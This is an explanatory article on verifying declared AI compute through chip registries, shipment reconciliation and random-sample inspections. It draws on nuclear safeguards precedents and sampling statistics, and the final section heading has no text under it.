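# Verifying Declared AI Compute by Registry and Physical Inspection, and the Politics of Inspector Access

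## AI chips, data centers and what verification means

Verifying AI compute means checking a state's reports of how many AI chips it holds and where it keeps them. Researchers began to work out how states could do this in 2023, often with a future agreement between the United States and China in mind. They assume that states distrust each other. A government that considers advanced AI dangerous may still refuse to slow its own work if it cannot tell whether its rivals have slowed theirs, because slowing alone would leave it behind.

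The simplest proposal needs little new technology. Each state declares its data centers and the number of AI chips in each, a central registry holds the records, and international inspectors visit and check a random sample of the chips. But governments and companies would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings, and no group of states has yet run such a regime.

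### Why count chips

An AI chip is a processor built for large-scale AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Training a large model means adjusting the numbers, called weights, that determine its behavior. To do this, a developer runs hundreds or thousands of these chips together for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange data quickly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers from its proposal, because their links are slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the definition in US export controls, which is based on a chip's total performance, its performance density, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect the definition to need revision as hardware changes.

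A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computers. There are tens of thousands in the world, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track the chips more than the buildings. Another is distributed training, in which distant sites train one model together. As the technique improves, a state could spread a forbidden project over many modest data centers.

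"Compute" can mean either the chips an actor holds or the number of operations those chips perform. A registry and its inspectors deal with the chips themselves. Because newer chips do far more work than older ones, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

AI development depends on compute, data and algorithms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of the three to control in a way that others can verify, because it is a physical asset. Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it without leaving a trace, whereas a chip is a single object that sits in one place, draws power, needs cooling and often carries a serial number burned in at the factory. Few firms can make these chips. According to Shavit, as of 2023 fewer than two dozen plants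 worldwide could produce chips at the 14-nanometer scale or finer, the scale used for efficient training chips. An inspectorate could track new chips from the factory onward.

Counting chips is easier than finding them, though. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they emit radiation. AI chips have no such signature, and Scher and Thiergart expect that lost or stolen ones would be hard to tell from other computers at a distance. A regime has a much better chance of accounting for chips if it knows about them from the start and keeps track of them than if it has to search for them later.

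### The scheme in four steps

Scher and Thiergart describe what they call a low-tech approach. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Each state declares the data centers where it houses AI chips. This answers the question of where, by the state's own account, the chips are.
2. The state identifies and counts the chips at each declared site, which answers how many there are and which ones.
3. A central registry records each chip's identifier, owner and location, and owners report every sale or move. Anyone with access to the registry can then look up where a given chip should be today.
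4. Inspectors visit declared sites and ask to see a random sample of the chips that the registry places there. This answers whether the records are true.

Only the inspection tests the claims produced by the other steps, which a state that means to cheat can falsify. Baker argues that the claims still help because a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. A rival would need to know about many of Russia's missile bases to disprove a reported total of its long-range missiles, but if Russia reports the number at each base, one visit may be enough. Lying can also lead to contradictions. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

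Inspectors who visit only occasionally could miss chips that are removed after one visit and returned before the next. Scher and Thiergart therefore add continuous monitoring, with cameras on the chips and controls on what enters and leaves the building. They also discuss location verification, in which a chip helps to prove its own location remotely, but in 2024 they judged that this would probably not be feasible for at least two years.

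### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares three data centers with 100,000 AI chips between them. Inspectors visit all three and find every chip they ask to see. They now have good evidence that the declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is true. But they have learned almost nothing about a fourth data center, with 30,000 chips, that the state left out. A declaration is complete only if it includes everything it should, and inspectors can't test that by sampling from the registry, because they can draw only chips that the registry lists.

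Nuclear inspectors learned the importance of this distinction from a failure in Iraq. For twenty years, the IAEA had concentrated in practice on the material and facilities that states declared. In 1991 it uncovered a hidden nuclear program in Iraq, even though Iraq had accepted its inspections. Two years later it started Programme 93+2, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary describes as an effort to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct.

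The same glossary lists three objectives for inspectors in a state under comprehensive inspection, and each has a counterpart for chips. The first is to detect diversion of declared material, which for chips would mean registered chips leaving a declared site without a report. The second is to detect undeclared production at declared facilities, and the nearest equivalent is a declared data center with more chips than its operator reported. The third is to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country, which for chips would include a hidden data center.

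Baker matches these violations with different checks. To detect diversion, inspectors name a random set of identifiers and ask the operator to produce the chips. To find unreported chips in a declared building, they count the chips in the server rooms, examine the identifiers of some of them, and compare the building with its floor plan to check for secret rooms. To find a hidden data center, they rely on satellites, records of equipment purchases, human sources and challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspect sites, declared or not. The random sample central to the low-tech scheme addresses only diversion, so inspectors also need the other methods to verify that the declaration is complete.

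Some doubt will remain even with that help. The IAEA states that absolute assurance is not possible. It aims instead for credible assurance, hoping that the risk of early detection will deter states from cheating, and calls the strength of that deterrent "essentially non-quantifiable."

If inspectors find the fourth data center, the other states have to decide how to respond, which is a question of enforcement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish verification, which detects non-compliance, from enforcement, which responds to it. They write that the response should fit the offense, so that small-scale chip smuggling draws a milder response than a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study. The distinction is less clear when a state turns inspectors away. Shavit compares this to a financial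 audit, where refusal to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a treaty could define refusal as a violation of its procedures.

### What a count leaves unknown

An inspector who finds 10,000 chips in a data center, as declared, still does not know what they are being used for. Shavit observes that training a model for a useful purpose requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Some owners also use AI chips for work unrelated to AI, such as climate modeling. Nuclear inspectors face a related difficulty, since the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if run longer and configured differently, bomb material. But they can have a laboratory analyze uranium samples, while an inspector cannot get comparable evidence by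 looking at a chip from outside.

To verify an agreement that only capped each state's stock of chips, inspectors would just need to count the chips. Much of the literature considers other rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, which would also require inspectors to examine how the chips are used. Inspectors would still need the count first, and Scher and Thiergart explain why with an accounting argument. One chip running for one hour supplies one chip-hour. Inspectors add up the available chip-hours, subtract those that the operator can show went to permitted work, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a violation.

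For example, a state with 10,000 declared chips would have 7.2 million chip-hours to account for over thirty days. If it could account for 96 percent of them, the remaining 288,000 chip-hours would equal 400 chips running for the month. But if the state also had 5,000 undeclared chips, they would supply another 3.6 million chip-hours, more than twelve times the unexplained remainder, and the accounting for the declared chips would no longer prove much.

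The number of missing chips that would matter depends on the rule being verified. By Shavit's figures, ten H100s running at full speed for a year could perform as many operations as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A projected training run about 400 times larger would take about 4,000 H100s. A registry that misses a modest number of chips could therefore support a rule on the largest training runs but be useless for a rule on small ones. The number it can afford to miss also shrinks over time, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

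### Where the proposal comes from

Shavit produced the first full technical design in 2023. It combined a directory of chip owners, serial-number checks on a random sample of chips, monitoring of chip factories, and firmware that would log traces of what each chip had trained. Also in 2023, Baker added the comparison with nuclear arms control and showed how inspectors could verify chip accounts mainly by methods with nuclear precedents, though he considered such accounts helpful but not sufficient. Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by what they require of the suspected state and of chip manufacturers. The methods range from satellites, which need no permission, to on-site inspections, which a state may regard as an intrusion on its sovereignty. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart distinguished the low-tech scheme from alternatives that rely on new chip features, and estimated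 how long each component would take.

Two long reports followed in July 2025. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, divided verification into checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones, and proposed six largely independent layers of verification. Harack and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, asked which kinds of agreement states could verify. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations, but could after about five years of serious effort.

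These six works agree on a good deal, but they are not fully independent because some of the same people worked on them. Baker wrote one and led another, Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and the researcher Miles Brundage worked on both 2025 reports.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that the low-tech scheme is "technically feasible today" but politically difficult, because it would require access for international inspectors or continuous monitoring. They estimate that a registry and checks on the identity and number of chips in data centers would each take less than a year to put in place. Both estimates are rough and assume that governments have strong political will, something like the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but on a global scale. A registry would also have to cover the millions of AI chips that already existed by late 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew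 of no central record of them.

Nobody has tried the scheme under a real agreement, so the evidence for and against it comes from elsewhere and varies in quality. The proposals are design studies, which can show that a scheme is coherent but not that it would withstand a state determined to evade it. Sampling statistics can reliably estimate what a random check would catch, provided the list being sampled is accurate. Bargaining theory helps explain why states refuse inspections that might benefit both sides. Arms control history shows how inspectors have fared in practice, though with different objects and different stakes. More closely related evidence comes from the checks that governments and companies now make on exported chips, and from estimates of how many chips have escaped export controls, though these estimates are necessarily indirect. What governments and AI companies have so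 far allowed outsiders to see is the most direct evidence on the problem of access.

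## How declarations and a central chip registry would work

States have to agree on what a record contains before inspectors can check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed proposal so far. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². No one could enforce those limits without knowing where the chips are, so the draft also sets rules for declaring, registering and moving them. The numbers in the draft are best guesses, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

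Two earlier designs help show which of these rules are matters of choice. In an appendix, Baker describes how states could account for AI chips using methods with nuclear precedents, though he labels the result "not a policy suggestion." Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler registry and estimate that states could set one up in under a year. Scher also worked on the draft treaty, so the treaty partly builds on that study.

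### Which chips count

Baker leaves open which chips a registry should cover, and Scher and Thiergart use the definition from US export rules. The draft treaty covers chips designed mainly for AI, and may also cover other hardware that owners can repurpose for it. Its drafters admit that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other chips, so they set a threshold for the total computing power of a group of chips. A state must declare any group above the threshold that could train or run AI models, whatever the chips were sold as.

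That size is 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A second limit, 1,280 gigabytes of memory, prevents owners from escaping the rule by using slower chips with a lot of memory. Chips belong to the same group if they sit in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

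Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the threshold partly because of how long a violation would take. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. But small groups of chips are hard to find. They think it would be easy to locate a data center with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The threshold is far below the size they are confident states could detect, so for the smallest sites the registry would depend heavily on owners reporting their own chips.

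An owner could also split a large group of chips into many small ones. The draft forbids this, along with rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But sites below the limit would not file declarations, so an inspectorate would have to learn of the splitting some other way. States must make "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales for signs of it. The draft does not require them to register every loose chip, because its drafters expect few to remain once the larger groups are on record.

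Any fixed threshold would also protect less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by banning research that makes training more efficient, which demands much more of states than a registry does. States that wanted only the registry would have to keep lowering the threshold and find smaller and smaller sites.

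### What an entry contains and when it changes

Under the draft, each state submits a register that gives the location, type and quantity of the chips in every covered group, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available," and the links between them. Inspectors need to know the links because they largely determine whether the chips could train a large model together.

The words "where available" weaken the register. If an operator reports 8,000 chips without identifiers, inspectors can count them but can't ask to see particular chips, and they might not notice if the operator showed them the same chips at two sites. Baker would avoid this problem by requiring every AI chip to have a unique identifier, so that a chip without one is itself a violation. He would also have states report each chip's technical specifications and keep similar accounts of chipmaking machines.

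Each entry in the simpler registry that Scher and Thiergart outlined includes the chip's owner. The draft treaty's list of registry fields omits the owner, although under another article of the treaty, the coalition's technical body would track every sale.

The two more detailed designs treat later events as follows.

| Event | Scher and colleagues | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | Every 90 days | Regularly, with no interval given |
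| Sale | Tracked; normally approved between member states and refused to outsiders | Owner is not among the listed fields |
| Move | 14 days' notice and approval; inspectors may watch | Allowed only between certain kinds of site, within a time limit |
| Repair | No separate rule; a broken chip counts as a working one | No separate rule; repair shops are not on the list of permitted sites |
| Scrapping | Supervised destruction and a certificate; no salvage of parts without permission | Inspectors attend, or owners store the chips until they are obsolete |

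Baker suggests that data centers and storage sites hold each chip for a minimum period between receiving it and shipping it, a rule the draft lacks. Otherwise, an operator could repeatedly tell inspectors that the chip they asked for had left for another site the day before. The minimum period is meant to ensure that inspectors always have enough chips to choose from.

Repair is the least developed part of both designs, and it could cause much of the daily work. If 5 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center failed each year, about 14 would fail each day. The draft requires 14 days' notice for any planned transfer, so an operator could not quickly send a failed chip back to its maker. Operators would probably store failed chips and ship them in batches. Inspectors would then have to count the stored chips as working, since someone might repair them in secret.

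### New chips

New chips are easier to register than existing ones because inspectors can record them before anyone buys them. Under the draft, monitoring would begin at fabrication and continue through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until the chip is installed in a declared data center. If monitors can't cover a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips until they can.

This is feasible only because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI, according to both Scher and colleagues and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the lithography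 machines for the most advanced logic chips. Shavit's count of fewer than two dozen plants was higher because it included every plant with fine enough technology, whether or not it made AI chips.

The short list does not cover China well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, measured by the chips' rated speed, after tighter US rules paused official Nvidia exports. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain but still consider production monitoring quite feasible. A regime that watched only TSMC and its customers would miss much of the computing power China adds each year, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese plants. China would also be unlikely to accept Taiwan as a party to the treaty. As a precedent, the draft cites Taiwan's admission of IAEA inspectors under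 a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Baker describes how inspectors could check a plant. To catch a manufacturer that reports too few chips, they could put instruments on the machines, compare output with purchases of raw materials, and monitor everything that leaves the site. To find undeclared machines, they could search the plant and check it against its floor plan. A manufacturer would then have to make a false production figure match the purchase records, the instrument readings and what inspectors saw leave the site, which is much harder than falsifying a single ledger.

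### Existing chips

Existing chips are harder to register because no one kept a central record of where they went. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because each side would assume that the other had not declared all of its chips.

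The drafters' method begins by legally requiring chip owners to report their chips. Governments then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They can also interview technicians who install data centers, and offer to buy chips from owners who would rather sell than register. The drafters argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through channels that left a record at some point.

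They would take the largest sites first:

- on day 1, sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents
- by day 10, sites with more than 1,000
- by day 100, sites with more than 100
- over the following two years, everything else above 16

Most AI chips are in a small number of very large data centers, so this order should bring most chips under monitoring quickly, even though covering most sites would take much longer. This projection is based on a statistical curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers, and small or secret clusters may not follow that curve.

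The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to locate and register every covered group and move it to a declared facility. If the smallest groups take two years, many states would be in breach for about twenty months even if they acted in good faith. That would weaken the trust the regime is meant to build and make deliberate delay hard to tell from ordinary slowness. A later deadline for small sites would remove the conflict, but the drafters note that staged deadlines give states more opportunity to hide chips.

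None of these schedules is based on a trial, and Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the tasks on which work must start early. Design studies are better at showing that each kind of cheating would face some check. Baker counts at least five layers of defense against any serious attempt to hold and use many chips at undeclared locations, and judges that some of them could catch a given attempt at least 90 percent of the time. But that is his own assessment of methods that no one has yet applied to chips. A government can't use it to estimate how many entries in an honest registry would be wrong, how many owners would ignore the duty to report, or how long an inventory would take. A test with a few cooperative data centers could answer some of these questions before any treaty existed, though it would provide less information about owners who did not want to cooperate.

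### Checking declarations against shipment records

Once a country has declared its chips, the registry's staff can compare the total with what manufacturers say they shipped there. If manufacturers shipped 500,000 AI chips to a country, the country declares 480,000, and owners can show that they scrapped another 12,000, then 8,000 chips are unaccounted for.

500,000 shipped − 480,000 declared − 12,000 scrapped = 8,000 unexplained

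The gap of 8,000 chips is 1.6 percent of those shipped. Using chip identifiers, staff can match the manufacturers' list against the declarations to see which chips are missing, who bought them and when. Matching also exposes errors that cancel out in the totals, such as a thousand chips declared twice and another thousand not declared.

A gap of this size can arise without anyone cheating. Some chips will be in transit or in a distributor's warehouse on the day of the count. A company may have resold some abroad, or thrown some away before it needed a certificate. When a manufacturer replaces a faulty chip under warranty, its records may show two shipments for one working chip. One company may count circuit boards while another counts the processors on them. Some chips will also be at sites too small to declare. Under the draft's limit, 500 owners with 16 H100s each would account for all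 8,000.

Suppose that investigators trace 3,000 of the 8,000 missing chips to warehouses, 2,000 to small sites and 1,500 to warranty replacements. The remaining 1,500 are only 0.3 percent of the original shipment, but they could be enough to violate a treaty as strict as the draft. If they were all H100s, connected in one place and running at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, they could perform the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in about eight days. All 8,000 could do it in a day and a half. Under such a treaty, investigators would need to know whether the missing chips are scattered among hundreds of owners or gathered in one building.

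The balance also depends on honest shipment records. A government that controls a chip manufacturer could have it under-report production by 50,000 chips and omit the same chips from its own declaration, so the two records would agree. Huawei's growing share of Chinese supply therefore matters for the registry, because a shipment record is much stronger evidence when it comes from a company outside the declaring state's control. For domestically made chips, inspectors would have to rely on their own monitoring of the plants. Smuggled chips cause a different error, since the manufacturer's records place them in the wrong country.

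### Moving chips into fewer buildings

The draft would also have states consolidate their chips, so that inspectors have fewer places to visit. Inspectors should be able to reach any covered group of chips within perhaps 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spreads its chips over too many sites to monitor, the coalition's technical body can order it to use fewer.

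Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are and keep operating once they had added security and monitoring equipment. Owners of groups of chips smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into shared facilities, but would keep legal title and could use the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, since many companies already rent chips in the cloud.

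Moving the chips could still be expensive for their owners, who would include startups and university laboratories. At the draft's 2025 price, 800 H100s are worth about $25 million. If they have a useful life of four years, each month they are switched off for the move wastes about $500,000 of that value. Some owners keep chips on their own premises because they do not want sensitive data to leave the building, and no subsidy would change that. The drafters accept that states may have to build new capacity to receive the chips. They suggest compensation and cheap electricity for owners, and note that the Constitution would require the US government to pay for any property it took.

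The largest drawback for governments may be military, because a defense ministry might see concentrated chips as a set of targets. The drafters consider concentration an advantage because it makes chips easier to watch and, if a state breaks the agreement, easier to disable, and that prospect should deter cheating.

Scher and Thiergart also favor centralizing compute, but they mainly mean having AI chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, so that fewer governments have to agree to monitoring. A state could pursue either kind of centralization without the other.

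Consolidation might become unnecessary if chips could securely report their own location and use. Scher and colleagues rely on an outside estimate that it would take two to five years to develop such features so that a capable state could not secretly defeat them. They think existing chips could then be retrofitted in a year or two if states were already tracking them. A simple registry would therefore be useful even to governments that intend to replace physical inspection with technology later.

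### Who would hold the registry, and who could read it

A national regulator is best placed to collect the data because it can compel owners to report and already handles confidential business information. But a rival government has little reason to believe the regulator's totals. *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

The draft therefore has each state gather its own data and submit the register to a Coalition Technical Body. This body reports to an Executive Council whose first two members, the United States and China, can each veto its decisions. Some other states might refuse to send their registers to an organization that two powers control. The technical body coordinates the states' own inspectors, who monitor consolidation. A parallel text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, instead has an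 international agency, the ISIA, oversee the process itself. *OHGOOD* proposes a body dedicated to keeping the directory of chip owners that Shavit called for.

Washington and Moscow verified their missile treaties by inspecting each other, without an international agency. Under the 1991 START I treaty, they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of declared weapons in a classified agreement. A bilateral chip registry of this kind would be less likely to leak because few people would see it. It would reassure third countries less, because they would have to trust the two powers' account of the results.

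It matters who can read the registry. A military could use a complete one to locate a rival's computing power, and a company could use it to learn how many chips its competitors have and how they connect them. Baker points out that nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. States might therefore accept disclosing data center locations to an inspectorate. Precedents for disclosing commercial details to a rival are harder to find. The draft suggests a cautious approach, in which international inspectors spot-check limited samples of sales data and national authorities keep the complete records.

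### Plan A and its tracking target

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, makes a registry part of a much larger plan. It describes a scenario called Plan A, presented as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan starts with joint control over the supply of new chips and common knowledge of where all existing chips are. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. There would be no single global regulator.

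The news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives the tracking target as 98.5 percent of chips, held at audited "whitesites." Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare. If both figures are right, states could meet the target without searching for small clusters, but only by tracking nearly every chip at the large sites. The country in the worked example, with 8,000 of its 500,000 chips unexplained, would narrowly miss the target at 98.4 percent.

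A target of 98.5 percent would be far too loose for the 2025 draft. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 150,000, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about two hours. Plan A can tolerate more missing chips because it lets declared projects keep advancing, slowly and in the open. Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. On this view, the important quantity is the size of the hidden stock relative to the declared one. The argument seems weaker for the mid-2030s, when the plan has declared projects pause for safety research. A hidden project has time to catch up during a pause, so the absolute number of missing chips matters again.

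Plan A also covers ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government running a covert project on consumer hardware would need something like 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers and could not collect them in secret. If consumer chip production were heading for about twice its current level, the plan suggests a cap-and-trade system for the chips, redesigning them so that they can't train AI, or both. These proposals are early, and a day after the release, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A* that "lots of work" remained and invited research on whether the plan is feasible.

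### Disclosure by companies

In November 2026, members of the same group proposed a version that does not need a treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) asks frontier AI companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and to let outside auditors check the reports. The aim is to enable companies to slow the development of more capable AI and prove they have done so.

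*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would declare its use of computing power. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the time, the chip-hours used and the person or account responsible. It converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sorts the jobs by purpose, counting idle chips separately. It then publishes the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance AI capabilities. In the paper's example, a company uses 66 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable before it slows down, and 20 percent afterwards.

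A state's chip registry lists where each chip is but not how it is used. A company's log shows what its chips did, but its listed fields include no location or serial number. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal to slow AI development would require auditors to confirm both that the chips they can see did what the company reported and that the company has no other chips.

Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant adversarial pressure. If that error is a share of the company's total computing power, auditors could easily tell 66 percent from 20, but they couldn't settle whether a company had kept to 20 percent or drifted to 24. The figure is also an estimate based on argument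 rather than on completed audits. The attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most include labeling capability work as something else and running it on computing power outside the company, and they warn that both can happen without deliberate deception. To detect work run outside the company, an auditor would need records from the companies that rent out chips as well as from the one under audit.

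## What inspecting a random sample of chips can prove

Checking every chip in a large registry would take too long, so inspectors can check a random sample instead. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, estimates that each inspection would probably take under ten minutes of staff time. At ten minutes each, 100,000 chips would take one inspector about eight years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough to catch diversion, because training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips. This is right when many chips are missing across many sites, but inspectors could easily miss a small number of missing chips, or a large number at a single site they did not visit.

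### How many chips to check

Suppose a state declares N chips and d of them are missing. Inspectors draw n identifiers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. They detect the violation if at least one is missing.

It is easiest to start with the chance that they detect nothing. Let C(N, n) stand for the number of different groups of n chips that inspectors could draw from N. Only C(N − d, n) of those groups consist entirely of chips that are still there. So:

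detection probability = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

If 2 of 10 declared chips are missing and inspectors check 3 of the 10 at random, there are 120 possible samples. Of these, 56 contain neither missing chip, so the inspectors have a 53 percent chance of detecting the violation.

When the sample is a small part of the stock, each draw has almost the same chance, d/N, of hitting a missing chip. The formula then simplifies:

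detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)^n

For a 95 percent chance of detection, n must be about ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d/N). The table applies this formula to a state with 100,000 declared chips and also shows the result of the rule nuclear inspectors use.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Sample by the simple formula | Sample by the nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 300 |
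| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 2,952 |

Inspectors can estimate the sample size they need by dividing 3 by the share of chips that are missing. For a given share, the size of the stock hardly matters, so a sample of 300 would detect a 1 percent shortfall among 100,000 chips or a million. But if a treaty is concerned with a fixed number of missing chips, a larger stock requires a larger sample. A thousand missing chips are 1 percent of 100,000 but only 0.01 percent of 10 million, which would require a sample of about 30,000.

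CNAS uses the simple formula for exported chips. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting that 10,000 chips are missing from a million, US officials would have to inspect 229 chips. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. Detecting 1,000 missing chips with the same confidence would take about 4,600 a year. That is close to the earlier estimate in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) that detecting smuggling on the scale of thousands of chips would take 5,000 inspections a year.

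A clean result at the 95 percent level means that if at least 1 percent of the chips had been missing, a random sample of 300 would have exposed the shortfall 19 times out of 20. The same sample would expose a shortfall of 0.1 percent only about a quarter of the time. A clean result does not mean that the state is 95 percent likely to be honest, because that probability also depends on how likely cheating seemed before the inspection. If a rival government thought a shortfall of at least 1 percent was as likely as not, a clean sample should lower its estimate from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If it was 90 percent sure of such a shortfall, its estimate should fall only to about 31 percent.

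### The nuclear rule

The IAEA calculates its samples as follows:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here β is the chance of missing the violation that the agency will accept, and D is the smallest number of missing items that would matter. Each missing item has an n/N chance of being sampled, so all D escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the rule. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact formula never requires more items than the IAEA's rule and requires at most three fewer.

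Nuclear inspectors base D on the "significant quantity," roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017) gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The significant quantity for this type of fuel is 75 kilograms, so a diverter would have to take 15 assemblies. For a 50 percent chance of detection, inspectors count all 100 assemblies and measure 5 of them.

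A chip treaty would have to define its own significant quantity. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, one candidate is the number of H100s that could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations between two quarterly inspections, which is about 130 on the draft's assumptions. If 130 of 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 2,280 at random to have a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

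States could also accept a lower detection probability. The IAEA commonly uses 90, 50 or 20 percent. Geist assigns the 90 percent level to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can be used directly in a bomb, so a 95 percent standard for chips would be stricter. Lower levels may be adequate if inspectors return often. If each quarterly inspection had a 50 percent chance of detecting a lasting shortfall, inspectors would have about a 94 percent chance of detecting it within a year.

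### Shavit's calculation

Shavit asks how many chips inspectors would have to check to catch a forbidden training run. In that design, a chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors look for a chip with a record from a forbidden run. They need at least s chips in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

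The formula has the same structure as the simple one for missing chips. H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations one chip performs per day, and T is the length of the run in days, so H/(aT) is the number of chips the run needs. Dividing by C, the state's total stock of chips, gives the share involved. The next bracket is the chance that a chip made at least one record during a monitoring period of Tₘ days, if it makes f records a day on average. p is the desired detection probability, and the last factor spreads the sample over the monitoring periods in the run.

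For a stock of 100,000 H100s and a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, Shavit calculates these yearly samples:

- about 24,300 chips for a run the size of GPT-3's
- about 2,980 for one the size of PaLM's, a Google model from 2022
- 771 for a run of about 10²⁵ operations
- 60 for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

Running fewer chips for longer would do little to help a state avoid detection. Even stretching a run to a hundred times its original length would lower the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because inspectors would draw many more samples during the run. A government could instead spread a run over several companies so that each contributed only a small share of its chips. To counter this, Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's whole stock of chips.

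Catching runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 checks a year if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of chips, and the estimate depends on chipmakers building in the logging firmware and on the list of chips being complete.

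### When the missing chips are all in one place

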